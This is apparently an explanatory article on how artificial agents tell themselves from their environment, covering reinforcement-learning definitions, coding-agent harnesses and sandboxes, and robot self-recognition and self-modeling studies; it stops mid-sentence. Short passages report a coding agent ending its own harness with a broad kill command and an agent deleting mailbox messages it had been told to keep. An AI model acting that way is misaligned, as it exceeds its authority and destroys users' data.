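# How artificial agents learn where they end and their environment begins

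## Four ways to draw the line between an agent and its environment

An artificial agent is a robot or computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Theorists call everything outside the agent its environment, and the line between the two is the boundary. The boundary matters most when an agent's actions can affect what keeps it running. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, to stop a web server, and the agent issues a command that stops every running program of the same type as the server. If the agent itself runs on one of those programs, as it does in this example, it stops too.

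That accident depended on four separate facts about the program that ran the agent. The agent's commands could reach the program, the program was arguably part of the agent, the agent could not work without it, and the user had never given the agent permission to stop it. The boundary can be drawn by control, body, dependence or authority. Each criterion puts it in a different place, and the best-known formal account of agents deals only with control.

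### The boundary in reinforcement learning

That account comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) set it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step *t*, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, *S*ₜ, and selects an action, *A*ₜ. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward, *R*ₜ₊₁, and a new state, *S*ₜ₊₁. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing that policy to collect more reward in the long run. A single function, *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*), describes the environment by giving the probability that state *s′* and reward *r* follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.

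Agents often see less than the full state. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore separates the environment's own state, which is generally private, from the observation that reaches the agent. The agent can construct a working state for itself from its history of observations, actions and rewards. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) strips the picture down further. An interface is a pair of sets, the possible actions 𝒜 and the possible observations *O*. An environment is a function from a history and an action to a probability distribution over observations, and an agent is a function from a history to a probability distribution over actions:

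*e* : ℋ × 𝒜 → Δ(*O*)  and  *λ* : ℋ → Δ(𝒜)

This definition treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. Such an agent, like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, has no parts that could break and no machine that could lose power. The definition also assumes the boundary between agent and environment, because somebody has to choose the interface, 𝒜 and *O*, before the agent can be defined.

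Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This includes a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors, and a person's muscles and skeleton. One of their examples is a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The actions are the voltages applied to the motor at each joint, and the states are the latest joint angles and velocities. The agent can choose any voltage, but the resulting angle also depends on the load and the friction in the joint. The reward is also outside the agent, even if the robot computes it internally, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left.

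Sutton and Barto place the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, however much the agent knows about what lies beyond it. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still fail to solve it. The boundary's position does depend on purpose. In an exercise on driving, they point out that the driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tires, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these and leave the answer to the reader.

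Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that there is no single correct boundary. In their view, nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on which one an observer picks. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what they act and perceive with, or another object in the room. They also consider a learning program that uses a neural network. An observer could count the whole network and the random-number generator as part of the agent, or only the network's last few layers, and the agent's best policy can change with that choice.

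Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. It gives good reason to think that no single line deserves to be called the boundary, but some questions about boundaries still have factual answers. For example, whether a robot stops when its power cable is unplugged does not depend on which frame the observer prefers.

### What a coding agent runs on

A coding agent acts through processes, which are running programs, rather than motors. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* explains that each process receives a unique number when it starts, called its process ID or PID, and also carries the PID of its parent, the process that created it. These links between parent and child form the process tree. A shell is a program that accepts text commands and starts other programs to carry them out, so most commands add a branch to the tree.

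An operating system bases a process's permissions on the user it runs as. Every process carries a user ID, which the system checks before letting the process open a file or send another process a signal, including one that ends it. A new process inherits its parent's IDs, so an agent that a person starts from their own account can end any process that the person could end, unless something else restricts it.

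Two common ways to restrict a program are the virtual machine and the container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. The US standards agency NIST (2017) describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because all the containers on one host share its kernel, the core of the operating system (Ubuntu, *What are containers?*). A container can hide the host's other processes from a program, but the program still stops if the host's kernel crashes.

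*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes coding agents as systems that use a language model to read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools. The model itself only takes in and returns text. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) puts it, the model "never acts on its own". The harness, a conventional program around the model, acts for it. The harness sends the model the task history and a list of available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command, the harness executes it, adds the output to the history and queries the model again. A reply without a tool call ends the loop and becomes the final answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the tool call is the action and its output is the observation.

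These parts can run on different machines. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and shell of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run on the user's machine, while the model typically runs on a server reached over the network. Codex sends the conversation with every request, so it does not rely on the server to store earlier requests. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

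### Control, body, dependence and authority

The control boundary is the line between what an agent's commands reliably change and what they do not. This test is looser than Sutton and Barto's because it includes effects that usually, but not always, follow a command. In the textbook chapter *Agents and Environments*, an agent issues a command to buy 12 rolls of paper at $2.10, but the store may have run out or the price may have changed. Under Sutton and Barto's stricter rule, the agent controls only the order, while under the looser test it also controls the purchase if orders nearly always go through. Similarly, the looser test counts a motor as under the agent's control until it jams. This test is practical for an agent that has to find its own boundary, because the agent can measure reliability by trying things.

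An agent's body is the set of physical parts, or the program and its running processes, that make up the agent. Textbooks differ on whether the body belongs inside the line. *Agents Situated in Environments* counts a whole robot as the agent, including its computational engine, its sensors and its actuators (the parts that move it). Sutton and Barto put the sensors and motors outside the line. The two views are compatible because the first describes a machine and the second describes a decision problem, but a reader who moves between them can easily mistake one line for the other.

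Research on people also treats control and body separately. In *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) distinguish the sense of agency, the sense of causing an action, from the sense of ownership, the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience. When someone else lifts a person's arm, the person still feels that the arm is theirs, but not that they moved it. The brain's working representation of the body's structure and position, called the body schema, draws on touch, vision and proprioception, the internal sense of where the limbs are. (In a robot, proprioception means the readings from its own joints, and a self-model is any representation the robot can use to predict its own state, shape, limits or behavior.) The body schema can stretch to include a tool in the hand. A computer's mouse pointer follows its user's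 intentions about as dependably as a finger does, but according to Nguyen and colleagues the body schema cannot include it, because the pointer is not continuous with the body.

The body of a language-model agent is harder to define, and developers use the terms differently. *Coding or Cheating?* reserves "agent" for the model operating within the harness. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness and treats the model as something the agent queries. Anthropic avoids the problem in its glossary for Claude Code, its coding product, by calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges that "harness" has no agreed definition either, and uses it for the full layer that surrounds the model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) holds that a language model has no natural, unique self-boundary, and lists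 five things that its "I" might refer to. When the question is what a stray command can destroy, it makes sense to count both the model and the running harness as the body, since the agent needs both to act.

An agent depends on anything whose loss would stop or impair it. The standard picture captures little of this dependence, as Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot shows. The robot runs on a battery, and the agent chooses between searching for cans, waiting, and, when the charge is low, going home to recharge. The charge level is part of the state, so the battery belongs to the environment. If the robot searches on a low charge, the battery runs flat with probability 1 − *β*, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the agent receives a reward of −3. In the model, the next state is a full battery and the agent carries on with its policy intact, so the penalty is the shutdown's only effect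 on the agent.

A coding agent depends on electricity, the kernel, the harness process, usually a network connection to the model, and the record of its own conversation. By default, Claude Code stores this record as a file in the user's home directory and reads it back when the user resumes a session. A careless delete command could remove the file if no safeguard stopped it.

Authority is what somebody has given the agent the right to change, which may be less than what it can change. Operating-system permissions match this authority only roughly, because they usually apply to the user's whole account rather than to the current task. Harnesses add finer controls. In Claude Code, permission rules can allow a tool call, deny it, or require the user's approval, and a sandbox limits which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. Codex has a sandbox for its own shell tool, and its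 harness also adds instructions to the prompt about which folders the agent may write to and when to ask for approval.

A sandbox reduces an agent's control, bringing it closer to the agent's authority. An instruction in a prompt leaves control unchanged and relies on the model to comply. In one test in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the original instructions told an agent not to delete any messages from a mailbox. A summary of the conversation omitted this instruction, and the agent deleted three messages. The agent had been able to delete messages from the start, and nobody had lifted the prohibition.

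### The four boundaries in two examples

A robot arm on a workbench holds a screwdriver and draws power through a cable from the wall. A second arm with its own controller works beside it. Elsewhere, a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's permissions and no sandbox. Its task is to repair a website, and it has started a test server that runs a temporary copy of the site for trying out changes. The developer has not mentioned that the laptop also holds a working password for the company's customer database.

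| Item | Control: do the agent's commands reliably change it? | Body: is it part of the agent? | Dependence: would its loss stop or impair the agent? | Authority: may the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot arm** | | | | |
| Screwdriver in its grip | Yes | Arguable | For this task only | Yes |
| Power cable | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second robot | No | No | No | No |
| **Coding agent** | | | | |
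| Harness | Yes, it can end it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test server | Yes | No | For this task only | Yes |
| Customer database | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent can damage things it does not control. The arm has no command that moves the cable, but a wide swing could tear it out of the wall. The danger is more direct for the coding agent, because a single shell command can stop the harness.

The test server is not part of the agent, even though the agent created it and it descends from the harness in the process tree. It can even outlive the shell that started it. A reply in *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up*, a thread on the support forum for the code editor Cursor, explains that ending an agent's terminal can leave its development server running in the background. The reply suggests looking up the PID of the process that occupies the server's port (its numbered network address on the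 machine) and ending that process. It also offers a command that ends every process whose description matches a pattern.

A PID identifies a single process, but a pattern can match several, which is how the accident with the web server happens. Many harnesses and test servers run on Node, a program that executes JavaScript. A command to end every process named "node" can therefore end the harness along with the test server, although the two differ in body, dependence and authority. The process tree would distinguish them, because the harness is above the agent's shell and the test server is below it.

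The tree does not help with the customer database, which may run on another machine. The password opens the database whether or not the developer meant the agent to use it, so the agent cannot learn the limits of its authority by testing what works.

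## Telling one's own body from other moving things

A robot can learn much about its own body by testing what works, although an agent cannot learn what it is permitted to change that way. Camera images have no labels that distinguish the robot's arm from a person's arm or from that of another robot of the same model. However, the commands the robot sends to its motors and the readings from its joints are unique to it, so whatever moves in step with these signals is probably part of the robot.

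Psychologists call a regular relation in time between an action and its effect temporal contingency. Early robots used it to check whether something moved at the right moment. Later robots also predicted where a hand should appear or what outline the whole body should have. Each of these methods fails in different situations.

### Felt and seen movement in infants

The idea came from research on infants. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, seated five-month-olds in front of two video screens. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed another infant's legs in identical booties. The infants spent 65 percent of their looking time on the other infant's legs, so they could evidently tell the two apart.

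They might have done so by looking down at their legs and comparing them with the pictures. In a second experiment, a tray and a large bib hid their legs, but the figure hardly changed, at 66 percent. In a third, the second screen showed a recording of the same infant in the same clothes, made a few minutes earlier. The infants could no longer tell the pictures apart by appearance, yet they looked at the recording 69 percent of the time. The remaining difference was that the movements in the live picture matched those the infant felt.

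Three-month-olds looked at the other infant's legs 47 percent of the time on average, which is close to chance, although most of them strongly favored one screen or the other. Bahrick and Watson suggested that a perfect match may mark the self, while an imperfect match marks other things and people. When an infant hits a toy, for example, the toy moves, but partly in its own way. They also pointed out that an infant could detect the match without understanding that the legs on the screen are its own. Similarly, a robot could label part of an image "self" without understanding that it is seeing its own body.

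Human learning of this kind may start before birth. According to Nguyen and colleagues, fetuses begin to move spontaneously at around seven or eight weeks. Once their sense of touch develops, these movements produce sensations, so a link can form between the two. Roboticists use a similar procedure called motor babbling, in which a robot makes random movements and records what happens.

### Timing the start of a movement

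*Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) tested the timing idea on a robot arm with six colored markers. The arm made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes while a camera on a tripod tracked the markers. Each time a marker started to move, the program added the time since the robot's last command to a histogram. The arm's own markers started to move after roughly the same delay every time, so their delays formed one peak. The delays for unrelated movements were spread across the histogram. The program ignored every bar lower than half the peak and averaged the delays in the remaining bars.

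The learned delay was about 1.03 seconds, which is long because the arm had a slow controller. When Stoytchev added a second arm that moved independently, the estimate changed by no more than a thousandth of a second.

The robot could then use this delay to classify markers. A movement counted as contingent if it started within 25 percent of the learned delay, or between 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command. The program calculated two ratios for each marker:

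*N* = contingent movements ÷ motor commands

*S* = contingent movements ÷ all observed movements of the marker

The first ratio, the necessity index, is high if the marker moves whenever the robot issues a command. The second, the sufficiency index, is high if the marker rarely moves at other times. A flag flapping in the wind might move after many of the robot's commands, but it also moves between them, so its sufficiency index is low. Stoytchev required both ratios to exceed 0.75 before the robot labeled a marker "self".

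At first, this rule rejected part of the robot's own body. The arm had three working joints, and a command could move any combination of them, which gave seven types of command. The markers on the wrist moved for all seven types, but those on the shoulder moved for only four. Stoytchev therefore calculated *N* separately for each type of command and accepted a marker if *N* was high for at least one. With this change, the robot correctly labeled all six of its own markers. In the test with the second arm, no marker on that arm had an *S* above 0.124. The second arm was a video effect made from footage of the first, so this tested the classification method rather than two robots in one room.

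### Comparing explanations for the same movement

A threshold gives only a yes or no. If a robot also needs to know how confident to be, it can use Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot sees a moving arm and initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the arm is its own. If the arm is its own, each movement matches the robot's commands with probability 0.9. If the arm belongs to someone else, a match happens by chance with probability 0.3. After three matches, the probability of "self" is:

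(0.5 × 0.9³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.96

Then the arm fails to match once, which has a probability of 0.1 if the arm is the robot's own and 0.7 if it is not. The probability of "self" falls to 0.79. Each match triples the odds of "self" and each mismatch divides them by seven, so the robot needs about two matches to recover from one mismatch. The calculation assumes that each observation is independent evidence. If a robot counted every video frame of a single movement as a new match, it could become far too confident.

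Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, used this kind of reasoning on Nico, a humanoid torso with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Nico watched the scene through a camera in its own right eye. For each object in view, its program compared three explanations:

- **Inanimate:** the object appears to move only at random, because of camera noise or because somebody dropped it.
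- **Self:** the object's movement depends on whether Nico's motors are running.
- **Animate other:** the object's movement depends on motors or muscles that Nico cannot observe, so the program has to estimate when they are active.

The program built the third explanation by copying the model that Nico had learned of itself and treating the motor activity as unknown, rather than by learning from people. This crudely assumes that people and Nico are about equally likely to appear to move when they are active, but the comparison depends mainly on whether the movement matches the activity of Nico's motors.

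The robot Nico started with every movement probability set to 0.5 and watched its arm for four minutes. It learned that its arm appeared to move with probability 0.73 when its motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. For inanimate objects, the probability was 0.02. If something moves while Nico's motors are running, that observation is about 36 times as likely under "self" as under "inanimate". If it moves while they are at rest, the observation has a probability of only 0.11 under "self", but 0.42 under "animate other" if the other agent's hidden motors are equally likely to be on or off.

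Gold and Scassellati then placed Nico in front of a mirror. Nico classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement, and an experimenter as "animate other" whether he sat nearly still, drank from a bottle or juggled. They repeated the procedure 20 times, and Nico was right every time. This task demands less than the mirror test psychologists give to animals, in which a chimpanzee, for example, has to use its reflection to find a spot of dye on its own face. Gold and Scassellati argued that their result still shows that a system can recognize its moving reflection without understanding other minds.

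### Predicting where the hand will appear

At any moment, Nico's program used only two facts: whether an object was moving and whether Nico's motors were running. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had their robot TIAGo, a wheeled humanoid with a seven-joint arm, predict a position as well. TIAGo waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror, pausing for a random time between waves.

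At first, TIAGo could not predict where its hand would appear in the mirror, and it did not recognize itself. It then collected up to 200 examples, for no more than 20 seconds, and trained a small neural network to predict the hand's position in the image from the angles of its joints. After that, it kept waving and compared each prediction with what the camera saw. If *e* is the gap between the predicted and observed positions and Σ is the amount of error that the network expects, each observation adds this much evidence for "self":

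−½ *e*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *e* + terms that do not depend on *e*

A small gap is therefore only weak evidence against "self", while a gap much larger than expected is strong evidence against it. The program also used a second network, trained before TIAGo had seen a mirror, to check whether the direction of movement in the image matched the arm's motion. It combined the two results over time into a probability that TIAGo was looking at itself.

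Lanillos and colleagues tested ten positions in front of the mirror, ten times each, and TIAGo recognized itself in every trial. They then ran the same number of trials with a similar robot making the same movements at different times. TIAGo could not learn a stable relation between its own joints and the other robot's hand, so its prediction errors stayed large and it classified the other robot as not itself. It did the same with a person who tried to copy its movements.

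The program could follow only one moving patch of the image, so the researchers never tested whether TIAGo could pick out its own body among several moving things. They also noticed a side effect of the controller, which moved TIAGo's arm in ways that reduced prediction error: the arm sometimes responded to the other agent's hand with movements that looked like imitation.

### Finding the character on a screen

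Software agents that play video games face a simpler version of the problem, because they have a character on the screen instead of a body. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) defines contingency awareness as recognizing that the agent controls some parts of a future observation, while the environment alone determines others. The paper presents a way to find the controllable parts of the screen and uses it to improve learning across 46 games.

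According to *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018), an earlier method needed extra labels from a game simulator. Choi and colleagues removed this requirement by training a neural network to infer the agent's last action from two consecutive frames. The network divided the screen into a grid and learned how much weight to give each cell. In *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars move whatever the player does. Only the chicken's movement reveals the player's action, so the network learned to give more weight to the cells containing the chicken.

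The agent then used the character's location to explore. It received a bonus of 1/√*n* for reaching a location, where *n* was the number of times it had been there before. This helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that gives few rewards and in which many learning programs had failed. A standard agent averaged 13 points without the location bonus and 6,635 with it. A version built on a different learning algorithm passed 11,000.

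This approach finds whatever reveals the agent's action, usually the character but possibly something else. It also loses track of the character when actions have no effect, such as mid-jump in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Of the four boundaries, the network locates part of the control boundary. A character on a screen has no motors or battery, so the agent learns nothing from it about the machine the agent runs on.

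### Matching a whole posture

Chen, Gao and colleagues reported the largest of these robot experiments in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (June 2026). They wanted a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, to pick out its own body in a scene that also contained a person or an identical robot. They did not tell the robot which body was its own or give it a diagram of its shape.

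The method relies on posture rather than on when a movement starts. Each image contains the robot's outline and one other. The robot's current joint angles should fit one of the outlines in the current image, although the robot has not yet learned which. The same angles are unlikely to fit either outline in an image from another time, because the robot will usually have moved.

This difference is enough to train a pair of neural networks. One turns the joint angles and the direction the robot faces into a short list of numbers, and the other does the same for each outline. The program measures the similarity between the robot's list and each of the two outlines, then blends the outlines' lists into one, giving more weight to the better match. Training rewards the networks when the joint angles are closer to the blend from the same image than to the blends from 31 other images. Machine-learning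 researchers call this contrastive training. For the joint angles of image *i*, the quantity to minimize is:

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / 0.01) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / 0.01) ]

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the joint angles from image *i* and the blended outlines from image *j*. A person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints, so giving it weight makes the right image harder to identify. The networks improve by giving more weight to the robot, even though nobody has labeled it.

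The weighting has to strongly favor the most similar outline. With Chen and colleagues' setting, an outline that is just 0.01 more similar than another receives about 97 percent of the weight. When they made the weighting much more even, accuracy fell from 99.69 to 68.84 percent.

They trained and tested the system on 25,667 real images of the robot with a person and, separately, on 9,000 simulated images of two identical humanoids. They compared it with a version that averaged the similarities of the two outlines, and with four vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Two of these were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which were among the leading commercial models of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

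| System | Robot and person (real) | Two identical robots (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same method with simple averaging | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The test with two identical robots matters most, because in the other test the system could in principle have learned to choose whichever outline looked like a robot. The comparison with the vision-language models is less even, because they received the image and a list of joint angles without any training on this robot, while the specialized system had thousands of examples. Their scores show that general visual knowledge did not let these models match joint angles to a visible posture, but leave open whether they could learn to do so with training.

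The study has several other limits. A fixed camera, 1.93 meters in front of the robot, took every real image, and the simulation copied this view. A robot at work normally uses cameras on its own body, which show only parts of that body. A separate program, Segment Anything Model 3, had already cut the bodies out of the image. One of the two candidates was always the robot itself, so the system never had to detect that it was out of view. Chen and colleagues did not test two physical humanoids together, or larger groups.

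### How wrong labels spoil a body model

Once the robot could find itself in an image, Chen and colleagues used the outlines it had selected to teach it the shape of its body. Earlier robots had learned such self-models while alone in view, so they did not have to work out which body to model. The new self-model is a neural network that predicts whether the robot's body occupies a given point in space, based on the robot's joint angles, position and orientation. The network learned this from the flat outlines by adjusting its predictions until the predicted body, seen from the camera, matched them.

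The researchers told the network which joints belonged to the torso and to each arm and leg, and they measured the camera's position and the region of space where the robot stood. But they did not give the network the lengths or shapes of the limbs.

The self-model's score was the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect prediction would score 1. The self-model scored 0.902 with the labels the robot had chosen for itself, the same as with perfectly correct labels.

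Chen and colleagues then swapped some of the robot's outlines for those of the other body. With 90 percent of the outlines correct, the score fell to 0.867, and a faint image of the other body began to appear in the predictions. The score fell to 0.770 with 80 percent correct, 0.522 with 60 percent, and 0.107 with half. Some of the last drop may come from the scoring method, which counts a point as part of the body only if the prediction is above 0.5. With half of the outlines wrong, many points on the real body would be near that threshold. But the score had already fallen a long way before then. A robot that often mistakes another body for its own will learn the wrong shape, and any plan based on that shape will contain the same error.

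The self-model was accurate enough to guide the physical robot. A person placed a small night-light on a table, and the robot used a model of its left hand to plan how to reach it. In 44 of 50 attempts, it came within 100 millimeters, close enough to switch on the light. In a second test, the researchers put a board with a round hole, 200 millimeters across, between the robot and the light. The robot had to plan a path for its arm through the hole without touching the board, and 10 of 14 plans reached the target.

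In a third test, the robot copied the postures of a person on video, with an average error of 36.1 millimeters, or about 2.7 percent of its height. The robot needed external support because its self-model describes shape but not weight or balance.

### Delays, imitators and borrowed movement

Each method has blind spots, and they become clearer in cases where movement and body come apart.

Stoytchev tested whether a robot could tell its own arm from a second arm that copied it 0.66 seconds later. The robot easily rejected the copy if it had already learned the delay between its commands and the movements it saw. If it had to learn that delay while the copy was in view, the histogram of delays had two peaks, at about 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, and the program settled on an average of 1.36. With a 25 percent tolerance, it would accept movements between 1.02 and 1.70 seconds after a command. Those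 limits almost exactly match the two arms' true delays, so the robot would have accepted some movements from both. Stoytchev considered constant imitation too unlikely in real life to justify changing the program.

The copy was the robot's own footage, shifted in time. The robot would therefore also reject a picture of itself on a screen with the same lag, because timing alone cannot separate a late picture of oneself from a good imitator. A language-model agent once made a similar mistake when it took its own messages for a twin's. On a live television picture, Stoytchev's robot recognized five of its six markers, once the program ignored periods when a marker was off the screen. It missed the sixth because the marker's color blended into the background.

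A very quick imitator is harder for a robot to distinguish from its own body. With Stoytchev's timing tolerance, a robot would mistake any copy that lagged by less than about a quarter of a second for itself. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledged that the TIAGo robot would make the same mistake with a perfectly synchronized robot, and noted that people also feel in control of an arm that follows their commands exactly.

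A robot can easily tell itself from an identical robot as long as the two do different things. Chen and colleagues paired their simulated robots at random, so the two rarely held the same pose. If they held the same pose and faced the same way, the system could not tell them apart, because it removes each outline's size and position before making the comparison. A robot that can't tell which body is its own could make an unusual movement, or pause for a random time as TIAGo did, and check which body does the same.

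**Body parts that do not move.** Nico could classify only its arm, because its program ignored anything that had stayed still since the start of the experiment, including the rest of its body. Gold and Scassellati suggested using depth to detect that the arm and torso were joined, but did not build this. Stoytchev's markers kept their labels when the arm stopped, but a marker on a base that never moved would never have been labelled "self". Posture matching avoids part of this problem because it compares whole outlines and can work on a single image of a motionless robot.

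This method also works for movements that the robot did not cause. If a person lifts the robot's arm, the joint readings change along with the image, so the outline still matches. A method based on commands would have no command to match to the movement. Psychologists observe this difference between ownership and agency in people.

A box on a table moves only when the robot's arm pushes it. Under Stoytchev's rule, its *S* would be high because it never moves on its own, but its *N* would be low because most commands leave it where it is. The robot would correctly label it "other". Nico might label the box "self" during a long, steady push, because the box would move when the motors ran and stop when they stopped.

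Stoytchev's rule would label a screwdriver held firmly in the robot's grip "self", because it moves with the wrist on every command and with the same delay. That label is useful when the robot plans a path through a narrow gap, since the screwdriver can hit things just as the hand can. But the rule doesn't identify what the robot needs in order to run, since it would label a power cable that never moves "other".

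## Learning the shape and movement of one's own body

A robot that has picked out its own arm in an image still can't predict where the arm will go next. For that it needs a body self-model, a function that takes the robot's joint angles or motor commands and returns the shape, position or motion of its body. The simplest kind returns the position of a single point, such as the hand. Take an arm with two joints that moves across a flat tabletop. If the upper arm has length *L*₁ and the forearm has length *L*₂, the hand's position is:

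*x* = *L*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *L*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

*y* = *L*₁ sin *θ*₁ + *L*₂ sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ is the shoulder's angle and *θ*₂ is how far the elbow bends. Engineers call such equations forward kinematics and usually derive them from the robot's design drawings. A robot can also learn them, or train a neural network that does the same job, by moving and observing what happens.

A self-model describes the robot's body and leaves out its task and surroundings, so the two equations hold whether the arm is stacking boxes or wiping the table. The function *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) from reinforcement learning instead combines the body, the surroundings and the reward, so a robot that switches tasks has to learn at least part of it again. A robot with a separate self-model can keep that model and add a description of its surroundings.

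*On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared self-modeling with learning each behavior directly. The advantage of self-modeling grew with the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move, and the correlation was strong (*R*² = 0.90).

### Rival models of one body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints, each with a sensor, and two more sensors that measured the tilt of its main body, but no camera. Its program was limited to flat arrangements of eight limbs, which could form a chain, a tree or anything in between.

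The robot learned in a cycle:

1. It made a random movement and recorded the resulting tilt.
2. The program searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. These were its candidate self-models.
3. The program tried out possible next movements on all 15 candidates and chose the movement for which their predictions differed most.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the candidates to fit all the data so far.

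If *m*ᵢ(*a*) is the tilt that candidate *i* predicts for movement *a*, and *D* measures the disagreement among the predictions, the program chose:

*a** = arg maxₐ *D*[*m*₁(*a*), …, *m*₁₅(*a*)]

Suppose two candidate models of a robot's body both fit the data, and both predict that lifting a front leg will tilt the body by 8 degrees. Lifting that leg cannot show which model is better. If one model predicts that lifting a back leg will tilt the body by 5 degrees and the other predicts 12, the robot should lift the back leg, because the result will count against at least one of them.

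After 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulated ones, the program used the most accurate candidate to design a walk. Bongard told Scientific American that the number of physical movements had to be small because a planetary rover that made hundreds of thousands of trial movements "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that moved at random. The robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 runs when it chose its movements, and in 7 and 8 runs with the random versions. With so few runs, some of that difference could be due to chance, and even the best version got the robot's structure wrong more than half the time.

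A robot has no true picture of its body to check a self-model against. The researchers used disagreement among the candidate models as a partial substitute, because it was usually smaller in runs where the best model was more accurate (a correlation of 0.425). They picked the run with the most agreement and used its best model to design 30 walks. On the physical robot, these walks produced clear forward movement, although the distances often differed from the predictions. The researchers thought friction, which is hard to simulate, was one likely reason.

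### From one point to the whole body

Thirteen years later, Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski built a robot arm that learned its self-model with a neural network. Evarts (2019) reports in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* that the arm had four degrees of freedom and moved at random along about 1,000 paths, recording 100 points on each. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the physical arm to within about four centimeters.

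The arm then used the self-model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position after each step, and 44 percent of the time when it had to rely on the self-model alone. Because feedback can make up for a poor self-model, success at a task is weak evidence that a robot's self-model is accurate unless the robot worked without feedback.

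A model that predicts only the hand's position gives no warning that the elbow is about to hit a shelf. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a network to represent the whole body of an arm with four controlled joints. The network takes a point in space, *X*, and the joint angles, *A*, and returns a signed distance:

SDF = *F*(*C*(*X*), *K*(*A*))

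One part of the network, *C*, processes a point in space, another, *K*, processes the robot's joint angles, and *F* combines their outputs. The result is zero if the point lies on the robot's surface; otherwise, its sign shows whether the point is inside or outside the body. A program can therefore check any point for any posture, including those the robot has never taken.

Five depth cameras collected the training data by recording the arm from the sides and from above while it moved at random. The 7,888 real examples took about eight seconds each to collect, or around 17 hours in total. After training, the network needed only the joint angles to make its predictions, which were accurate to about one percent of the workspace, the region in which the robot operates.

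The program checks for collisions by adding up the network's outputs for points spread over an obstacle's surface. If the sum falls below a small threshold, the program treats the posture as a collision. In 100 simulated tasks, the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a 20-centimeter block. The planner produced 95 paths that the self-model predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were. The paper reports a success rate of 96.84 percent, which excludes the five tasks for which the planner found no path.

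Learning the whole body also improved predictions of the hand's position. When the researchers reused the trained *K* for this task, the error was about 0.5 centimeters, compared with 1.3 centimeters for an identical network trained only to predict the hand's position.

### Learning from one camera

Five calibrated depth cameras are a lot of equipment for a robot that has to work outside a laboratory. Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary color camera, placed a meter from a four-joint arm, in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

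A single fixed camera can capture a three-dimensional shape because the arm turns. When the arm rotates at its base, the camera sees a new side of it, just as if the arm had stayed still and the camera had moved around it. The program used this equivalence directly. Before it passed a point *X* to the network, it reversed the rotation *T* of the first two joints:

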